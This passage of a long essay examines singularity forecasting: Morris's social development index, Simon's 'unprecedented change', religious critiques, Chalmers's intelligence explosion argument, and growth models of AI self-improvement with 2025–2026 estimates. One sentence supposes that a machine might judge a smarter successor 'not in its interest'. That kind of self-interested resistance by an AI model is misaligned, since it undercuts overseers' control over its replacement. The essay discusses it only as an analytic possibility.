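Morris built the most ambitious scale for comparing societies across such changes. He introduced it in *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) and expanded it in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). He wanted to know whether the West's dominance had ancient causes or was a recent accident, and he thought that scholars on the two sides were talking past each other because they measured different things. He therefore set out to measure "social development", which he defined as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. The index has four components:

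- **Energy capture:** the energy that each person uses per day in food, fuel and raw materials.
- **Organisation:** the population of the largest city, as a stand-in for a society's ability to organise itself.
- **War-making capacity:** the strength of its armed forces and weapons.
- **Information technology:** how many people can read, write and calculate, and how well, multiplied by a factor for the technology they use.

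Morris allotted up to 1,000 points for the year 2000, with 250 for each component. The society that ranked highest on a component that year received all 250, and he scored every other society in proportion. Americans each used about 230,000 kilocalories a day, so 920 kilocalories earned one point. The Japanese each used 104,000 and scored 113. For information technology, Morris gave both countries 100 points for skills in 2000. He then multiplied the American score by 2.5 and the Japanese score by 1.89, because computers and the internet were more widespread in the United States. Japan in 1900 had 30 points for skills but little electrical technology, so its multiplier was only 0.01.

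He scored only the most developed part of each region. For the West, that meant France, Britain and the Netherlands in 1700 and the United States in 2000.

| Component | West in 1700 | West in 2000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 34.87 | 250.00 | 7-fold |
| Organisation | 5.62 | 156.37 | 28-fold |
| War-making capacity | 0.35 | 250.00 | about 700-fold |
| Information technology | 0.14 | 250.00 | about 1,800-fold |
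| Total | 40.98 | 906.37 | 22-fold |

The East was slightly ahead in 1700. Morris prints its total as 45.29, although its four components add up to 42.29. By 2000 the East's total had risen to 564.83.

On an ordinary graph, these scores are nearly flat for almost 16,000 years and then turn sharply upwards around 1800, but on a logarithmic graph they rise for most of the period. Morris preferred the logarithmic graph and concluded that the growth since 1800 was an extreme case of a pattern thousands of years old, rather than "a complete break with previous human history".

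His own scores support Shalizi more than that conclusion does. From 1400 BC, when the scores begin to come every century, until 1800, the Western total never rose by more than 24 percent in a century. It then rose by 236 percent in the nineteenth century and 432 percent in the twentieth, so the logarithmic graph also bends sharply. But the scores do not support Shalizi's closing date, because more than four-fifths of the West's total rise since 14,000 BC came after 1900.

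### What the scale can and cannot compare

The index is the best available test of the claim that a break could leave no common scale. It shows that a scale can still apply after an enormous change, since a kilocalorie was the same amount of energy in 1700 as it is now. But the size of the total change depends on Morris's choice, made for convenience, to award the 250 points for each component to the leading society of the year 2000. The table applies his rule to other years.

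| Year that sets the points | West in 1700 | West in 2000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 41 | 906 | 22-fold |
| 1900 | 138 | 33,300 | 240-fold |
| 1700 | 973 | 633,000 | 650-fold |

The results differ so much because energy capture rose 7-fold while information technology rose about 1,800-fold, and the year used to set the points determines how much each counts. With Morris's choice of year, energy makes up 85 percent of the Western score in 1700 but only 28 percent in 2000. Nothing in the historical record shows which year is right.

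This supports a weak version of the measurement claim. Each component has a common scale, but social development as a whole has no single correct scale, so we can't say definitively how many times more developed the West became. The West certainly became more developed, because it scored higher on all four components in 2000 and would rank higher whichever year was used to set the points. The ranking would be doubtful only for a society that gained on some components and lost on others, such as one with vast computing power and no cities.

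The scale also captures very little of what early societies did. Morris gives hunter-gatherers in 14,000 BC a score of 4.36, all of it for energy. Yet he describes burials about 32,000 years old at Sungir, near Moscow, where people had sewn thousands of beads onto the clothes of the dead and spent hundreds of hours straightening mammoth tusks into rods. He says that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would assume they belonged to a powerful chief and his family. The people who organised this work would still score zero for organisation, because the index measures it by city size.

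Morris accepts that any such index will be wrong and asks only how large the errors are. He calculates that errors of 10 percent would not change his conclusions about East and West, but errors of 20 percent would. He also insists that the scores do not measure worth or happiness. Modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, but it doesn't follow that its people are wiser or happier. Someone who cares most about worth or happiness can accept every score and still ask whether the two societies can be compared in those respects.

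### Five thousand points by 2100

Morris saw good reason to expect both regions to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. In the interview he says he projected the trends forward linearly, but he must mean a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If the West gained as many points in this century as in the last, it would reach only about 1,640. If it repeated the twentieth century's 5.3-fold growth, it would reach about 4,800, and its rise over this century would be more than four times its rise from the Ice Age to 2000.

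Morris first tried to picture this world by multiplying everything, with cities four times as large and four times as much energy, but decided that this "misses the point". People in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries wrote plenty about the future, but on the whole could not imagine even the questions that would have led them to a world like ours. He argues that a hunter-gatherer told that the economy would become 30 times as large could grasp the number but not what it would involve, because no society of hunter-gatherers can grow that much. Its members would have to settle in villages, farm and eventually obey kings. Morris infers that growth on the scale he projects would transform us just as thoroughly, and that "the boundaries of humanity as we know it" will probably end within a century.

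His scale would then fail because energy capture is an average per person, not because the numbers would be too large. If minds can copy themselves and merge, as Vinge expected, one observer might count one person in a building full of computers and another might count a million, so their figures for energy use per person would differ by a factor of a million. City size would mean little for minds that live in no particular place, and literacy rates would be useless if every mind could read. Total energy use would still be measurable. A break in identity could therefore cause a partial break in measurement, by removing the person as the unit of most social statistics.

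Morris considers three futures in which humanity goes extinct, turns into something superhuman, or carries on much as now with better gadgets. He dismisses the third as "staggeringly unlikely". He says the original *Star Trek* put the society of 1960s Los Angeles on a starship, whereas people who could really travel between the stars would have changed in every other way too. He also doubts that the Earth has enough resources for more growth of the same kind. He thinks nuclear war is the greatest danger, because the world still has enough warheads to fight the Second World War in a single day, but he is inclined to be optimistic.

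Morris's own index counts against leaving only two options, dying out or becoming superhuman. The Western score was 43 in AD 100, fell to 28 by 700 and was still only 41 in 1700, so a society can evidently spend sixteen centuries below its previous peak without doing either. Morris says that forecasters must allow for such dark ages. Nuclear weapons and scarce resources may make another long stagnation more dangerous than the last, but they don't make it staggeringly unlikely.

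Morris warns against assuming that the future will resemble the present. His example is a turkey that eats its corn every morning and concludes that all is well, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. The example applies equally well to projecting trends, since the turkey's weight had been rising steadily all year.

Other historians have given these forecasts a mixed reception. According to Morris, the kindest say it is nice to interest a wider audience but the work is not really serious. He traces this attitude to the nineteenth century, when university historians defined their profession by archival research and looked down on writers with grand schemes of social progress. He thinks the critics have a point, because there is no evidence for things that have not happened yet.

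### Koselleck, Simon and unprecedented change

The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon asks how expecting a future like the one Morris describes affects people's idea of history, a question that does not require forecasts. His answer builds on two terms that the German historian Reinhart Koselleck set out in the essays collected as *Futures Past* (1979).

Koselleck's "space of experience" is the past that people remember or that others have handed down to them. The "horizon of expectation" is the future they hope for, fear or plan for. For a peasant in 1500, the two nearly coincided in worldly matters. Next year's harvest would be better or worse, but it would be the same kind of event. Koselleck argued that from about 1750 Europeans increasingly expected things that nobody had experienced. They did not feel cut off from the past, however, because they had begun to think of history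 as a single process. They saw the future as a further stage in the progress of something that already existed, such as a nation, freedom or humanity.

This is the modern idea of history, and Simon thinks that people in Western societies are losing it. *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* (Simon 2018) explains how this idea used to guide action. Historians told stories that helped people build nations, and philosophers told a story about history as a whole. After the Second World War, scepticism discredited both kinds of story, yet people continued to expect enormous changes. *History Begins in the Future* (Simon 2018) opens with the film *Her*, in which a person falls in love with an artificially intelligent operating system. Simon's title suggests that the film is connected with history, because a sense of history depends on what people expect. Most viewers,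 Simon writes, would see no such connection, because the film is about the future.

Simon calls the new kind of expectation "unprecedented change", meaning change that people do not see as developing from any past condition. In an excerpt from his book *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), Simon (2020) contrasts the gradual utopias of the modern period with the ecological and technological disasters that people now fear. A nineteenth-century reformer could work towards a better society in stages, whereas these disasters would befall humanity as a sudden event. *Futuros em fuga, tecnologia e o colapso do entendimento* (Simon and Narita 2020), a later interview published in Portuguese, has the phrase "collapse of understanding" in its title. Of the four senses, this is chiefly a break in explanation.

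The pattern may be older than Simon thinks. Medieval Christians also expected a sudden end, rather than one brought about gradually by human effort. Simon could answer that they knew the story and its author, whereas nobody has a story that leads to a machine takeover. Adams is harder for him to answer because by 1909, well before the Second World War, Adams already expected human thought to change as abruptly as water turning to steam.

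Simon's concept of unprecedented change also fits some futurists much better than others. Vinge's opaque wall is a good example of it, but Kurzweil's singularity is almost the opposite. Fisher and Severini note that he extends his law of accelerating returns back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the growth of order "the ultimate story of our world". This applies the modern idea of history to the whole universe and gives intelligence the role that earlier philosophers gave to freedom. Hanson also expects another jump because there have been earlier ones.

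"Unprecedented change" also describes how an event looks before it happens. If machines take over the world, later historians will presumably be able to trace the event back through the transistor and the steam engine. This is no objection to Simon as long as he is describing what people expect. His account could then be accurate even if no singularity ever comes, so it is not evidence that one will.

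### The charge of religion

Kurzweil's cosmic story has led many critics to describe the singularity as a religious belief. He has called the singularity our "destiny", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The religion scholar Robert Geraci compared such ideas with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Both promise an escape from a flawed world into a new one, where people will live on in purified bodies or as software. Geraci also argued that these promises bring AI researchers prestige and funding. The philosopher John Gray saw Kurzweil's ideas as an old hope of immortality presented as science.

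These comparisons concern the origin and appeal of the belief but do not settle whether it is true, because a person can believe something true for a poor reason. Someone who expects mind uploading because they long to live forever may still be right.

In a 2012 paper, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the more damaging charge that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith without adequate evidence or argument. They expressly do not conclude that the singularity will never happen, and a believer can answer their charge only with a better argument. Chalmers tried to provide one for the intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil does not when he talks about destiny.

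The technology critic Evgeny Morozov uses the word "epochalism" for the habit of thinking that one's own age is uniquely important. Writers on the singularity have often shown it. Adams, Good and Vinge wrote decades apart, and each expected the great change within a few decades. If people feel this way in every age, the feeling is very weak evidence that the present age is special.

Epochalism is a good reason to ignore a feeling that the times are exceptional, but measurements can still show that they are. On Morris's index, 72 percent of the West's rise between 14,000 BC and 1900 occurred in the last hundred years of that period. For the period ending in 2000, the figure is 82 percent. An observer in either year would have been right to say that the past hundred years had outdone all earlier history.

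The philosopher Alfred Nordmann found a related fault in arguments about future technologies. In "If and Then" (2007), he described sentences that begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand for immediate attention. An example is the claim that if people could one day merge with machines, then we must decide now who will have the right to do so. The second half of the sentence treats the merger as something that will happen. Long arguments make the mistake worse. If an outcome requires three steps, and each has a 50 percent chance once the one before has happened, the outcome has a 12.5 percent chance. But a writer who spends a chapter on each step may leave readers feeling that it is nearly certain.

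Nordmann's objection is about reasoning and priorities, so it does not show that any particular forecast is false. Nor does it show that people should ignore unlikely events, since householders insure against fires that will probably never happen. But they pay a premium that reflects the risk and do not act as if the fire had already started.

In "The Politics of Superintelligence", an essay for the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, James O'Sullivan treats predictions of superintelligence as a political story that benefits the companies telling it and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This argument about motive is a reason to discount what executives say about their own products, but their motives don't affect whether the predictions are correct.

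People on the other side make the same accusation. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen said that some people who warn about AI are chief executives who would profit from regulation that kept out competitors. If both hopes and fears about AI can serve somebody's interests, looking for motives will not show which are justified.

### Fisher and Severini's two camps

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to people's views of history. They distinguish "transformationalists", who largely take for granted that AI could soon match people across many tasks and so transform society, from "skeptics", who doubt this. They divide each camp into strong and weak versions.

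| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely if certain conditions hold (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) |

They count Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among the strong transformationalists. They also find views close to Boden's among economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

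The weak skeptics have a good deal in common with Kurzweil. Modis, for example, shares his assumption that one kind of curve can describe all of technological history, and disagrees only about its shape. The weak transformationalists may also depend on the strong ones more than they admit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom based his expectations on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But in the more recent survey, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to attend and to answer.

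According to Fisher and Severini, anyone with a view on AI's long-term effects has to answer three questions, if only by assumption:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
2. How far ahead can people make useful predictions about technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady pace or stagnate?

Fisher and Severini conclude that science cannot prove any of the answers, and that technical experts therefore have no special authority over them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has similarly attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and part of his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and they blame universities for leaving such long-range questions to people in the technology industry.

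They are right that an engineer can know how to build an AI system without knowing the shape of history. But asking for proof sets the standard too high. Evidence can make an answer more or less likely without proving it, and researchers can collect evidence on at least two of the three questions. If engineers build a machine that does all the intellectual work people do, that will settle the first question for practical purposes, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the machine is truly intelligent.

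The third question is partly a matter of measurement. Fisher and Severini describe it as a contest between innovations and "bottlenecks", the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. In their account, a singularity occurs if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, and technology stagnates if they multiply more slowly. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, the number of researchers would then have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 percent a year. Human populations cannot grow that fast for long, but the number of machines doing research might grow much faster.

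Fisher and Severini also exaggerate what a transformationalist must believe. They say the position requires that AI is feasible, that history follows a constant long-term pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil's argument depends on all three claims, but Good's depends only on the first and on his premise that machines can keep designing better machines. Historians have no special knowledge of whether that premise is true, but engineers can test it.

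## Whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden break, 2010 to 2026

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed, without defending the premise, that each machine could produce a better one. The speed of this process matters to whether it would cause a break in prediction or in explanation. Gradual change would give people time to correct their forecasts and explanations, but a sudden explosion might not.

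### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers tried to supply the missing defence in 2010. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, all of which hold only if no "defeater" intervenes:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
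3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within centuries.

On these timescales, the conclusion could be true even if nobody now alive saw the result. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war could set technology back, or governments could ban the research. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

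He offered two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He admitted that AI researchers had a long record of failed predictions. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

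The second premise depends on how people first build AI, because improving some methods would not produce more intelligent systems. Parents who got better at reproduction would not have cleverer children, and a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. The companies that build today's leading AI systems have done both many times, so this premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

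The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creators and also 10 percent better at designing machines, it can build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

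Proportionality gives exponential growth, which need not be sudden. At 10 percent per generation and one generation a year, machines would take 49 years to reach 100 times the starting level. To get a sudden jump, he adds a "speed explosion", in which each machine also runs twice as fast as the one before. If the first redesign takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He accepts that physical limits would stop this process before infinity, but expects them to lie far above human ability.

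The argument needs a scale of intelligence on which a 10 percent difference is meaningful. Chalmers concedes that it would fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one, and offers a second version that does not rely on general intelligence. This version needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. He finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The resulting explosion would transform only the parts of life that depend on the abilities involved.

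He also describes several ways the explosion could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to ours, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. The ability that grows explosively may have little connection with other abilities. Something could also prevent people or machines from using the abilities they have, and he considers a lack of will the most likely of these defeaters. People might decide not to build the machines, or a machine might realise that a more intelligent successor was not in its interest.

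### Why the gains might shrink

The article drew 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in a later reply. The article's weakest point is its defence of proportionality. Chalmers argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are good, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct evidence.

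Walsh, a computer scientist, had made a similar distinction in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that it would improve itself at a runaway pace. He pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but that this had not improved their learning algorithms. Improvements to those algorithms had come from people. People also find it easier to learn a new task than to become better learners in general.

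The distinction matters less for a system whose task is AI research. Unlike a speech recogniser, a program that writes and tests training code can help to design its successor, and AI companies now use such programs every day.

Walsh also expected diminishing returns. If each gain is half the previous one, total improvement is limited. If gains shrink more slowly, capability can grow without limit but still too slowly for an explosion. For example, if the nth generation improves capability by 10 percent divided by n, the first four gains are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent, and capability takes about 620 generations to double.

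Faster computers also help little with some problems. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Walsh grants that shortcuts often give good approximate answers to such problems.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but only because the industry increased its research enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. The chip figure comes from Bloom and his co-authors, who also found that research productivity in the economy as a whole halved every 13 years.

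Futurists answer that automated researchers could multiply much faster than the 5.5 percent a year needed to offset that halving. Thorstad replies that new ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but the result depends on whether the researchers multiply and improve fast enough to make up for it.

His own example of chips illustrates this. Research increased eighteen-fold over 43 years, or about 7 percent a year, while the number of transistors grew by about 41 percent a year. If chips had done the research themselves, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research, the industry would have grown faster and faster without hiring anyone.

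Thorstad gives a separate reason to doubt that more transistors would have done so much more research. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

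Bottlenecks are another difficulty. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the people who review code have become the constraint as Claude writes more of it. A tenfold limit would rule out an explosion, but it would still allow a decade of progress in a year, which would be sudden by most standards.

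Physical limits also slow growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for much longer.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper, defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics. It defines the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Thorstad, one of the critics, argues against the much stronger claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed people by orders of magnitude. Someone could accept all his objections and still expect the weaker kind of singularity.

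### The condition for an explosion

Much of this disagreement comes down to one number, the exponent in the general growth equation that Sandberg discusses. With I for the capability of AI systems, c for a constant and p for the exponent, the equation is

dI/dt = cI^p.

As I rises, its percentage growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays the same if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1. If I starts at 1 and c is 0.2 per year, the solutions are:

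- p = 0.5: √I rises by 0.1 a year, so I = (1 + 0.1t)².
- p = 1: I = e^(0.2t).
- p = 1.5: 1/√I falls by 0.1 a year, so I = 1/(1 − 0.1t)².

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 3.24 | 4.95 | 25.00 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100.00 |
| 9.9 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no value |

Only p = 1.5 gives a finite-time singularity, at year 10, when 1/√I reaches zero. With p = 0.5, capability still grows without limit, but a thousandfold increase takes 306 years. The same increase takes 35 years with p = 1 and less than ten with p = 1.5. The three curves are hard to tell apart at first because they all start by growing 20 percent a year.

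*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks p into parts that researchers could measure. In the paper's model, the growing quantity is algorithmic efficiency. When it triples, developers can reach the same performance with a third of the computing. Past discoveries affect p directly, because they use up the easy ideas but also provide tools for finding new ones. They also affect it indirectly, by making AI systems more capable and so better at research. If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing.

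In this model, full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. A laboratory with no human researchers and a p of 0.5 would improve by a smaller percentage each year.

The value of p can also change over time, so Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. For example, if a program already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency, an AI system can at most double its speed. After that, progress on that part stops and the rest of the process becomes the bottleneck.

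In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) arrives at a similar condition. His model compares how much each improvement boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. The ratio of the two works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, so improvements amplify one another if it is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When the ratio is only just above 1, the amplification may be too slow to notice. Heavy spending can also bring fast progress even when the ratio is below 1. How steeply test scores rise therefore doesn't prove whether AI is amplifying its own progress.

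In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build and test each new system also limits the pace. If the ratio is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, an advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however many computers the laboratory buys. That is fast, but far slower than an explosion lasting hours or days. Several laboratories could also cross the threshold of 1 together, even if none would alone. If two similar laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's, their joint ratio is 1.1.

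### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

To estimate how close AI research is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, whose product must exceed 1.

The first number is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Bloom and his co-authors measure research productivity differently, as percentage growth per unit of effort. By their measure, the productivity of AI research has halved about every eight months, because effort has tripled each year while the growth rate of efficiency has stayed the same. The 13-year figure for the whole economy therefore understates how quickly the number of AI researchers must grow.

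The second number is how much an increase in AI capability adds to research effort, and the third is how much better algorithms add to capability. They estimate the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

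They compare this threshold with a rough estimate from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

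The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, warns that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Faster engineers also do not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments need computing power. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of costs in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3 percent per point.

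The threshold is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows the threshold for several published estimates of that rate, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
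| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. That estimate can be checked against the index. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year and the computing used for training quadruples, the combined gain is a factor of 12, and 6.5 × ln 12 gives a rise of about 16 points. If algorithms improved tenfold instead, with the same growth in computing, the rise would be about 24 points. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

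That looks like growth from ordinary increases in research and computing, with little extra contribution from AI. But the check is not fully independent, because the figure of 6.5 comes from the same index. There are also few reliable figures for training computing since 2024.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. Each of the last four points would then have added about 19 percent, above the threshold of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

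Several measurements suggest that AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

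In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. It has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because, even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, the other 74 percent would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. Claude's share would have to pass half before the speed could double in this way.

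Forecasts of automation do not establish the value of p either. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. A paper by 22 researchers, dated 28 September 2026, includes tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both forecasts could be right even if returns to research kept falling. In an August 2025 METR study of a more closely related question, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective computing, which combines algorithms and hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 8 percent.

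Outsiders have little evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic accepts that public tests cannot show this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the available information comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It concludes that an extreme explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out. The lack of evidence also limits prediction, but better records could reduce this problem. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

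### How quickly society would change

AI research could accelerate without changing much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy needs. Chalmers had earlier asked whether an ability that grew explosively would be connected to any other. AI improves most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, games and software. Machines might therefore solve famous mathematical problems while messier work barely changed. But a narrow system might discover a much better method of learning, and the acceleration would then spread.

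Even broadly capable AI takes time to put to use. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Factories had access to electric power for decades before it greatly raised their output, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will have time to adapt and will stay in control, not that AI is unimportant. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

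Adoption has been slow so far by at least one measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and co-authors in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Deliberate resistance may slow adoption further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, a small example of the active prevention that Chalmers lists among his defeaters.

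The comparison with electricity works less well for the AI companies themselves, because a company that uses its own AI to improve its next AI does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. It needs money for computing, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that one firm's growing revenue can pay for more chips and data even if AI has little effect on the wider economy. Capabilities could therefore build up inside a few companies long before most people used them.

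William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, leaving governments only those years to make a century's worth of difficult decisions. Their essay appeared shortly before Narayanan and Kapoor's and is not a direct reply to it, but it identifies a weakness in the argument from slow adoption, because a new weapon can change society even if only one government adopts it.

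Steady exponential growth would also be enough to change society greatly, without an intelligence explosion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers three futures: progress stalls, AI makes people steadily more productive while they keep control of its direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself on the second path, on which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

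If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, such a change would take decades. It could still be enormous, as it was when factories eventually reorganised around the electric motor. A society that took fifty years to hand most of its work to machines could end up as different from ours as one that took five, but its people would have fifty years to notice the change and correct their forecasts.

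## The singularity as a race between nations, 1993 to 2026

Governments and companies could agree to spread such a change over fifty years, but many writers think competition would prevent them from doing so. The original concept did not include competition. Good defined the intelligence explosion by what machines could do, and Kurzweil described the singularity by how fast technology improves. Neither mentioned a rival, and "the race" in Ulam's sentence meant the human species.

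In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, competition will make it happen, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competitors would favour more dangerous machines.

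This argument works even if no country wants a singularity, as long as each would rather have the technology than let a rival be the only one to have it, and doubts that the rival would keep a promise to stop. Vinge took both conditions for granted.

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Fisher and Severini propose a third mechanism, the "competition explosion", which they trace to Vinge. They also argue that states and companies that think human-level AI is inevitable feel great pressure to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

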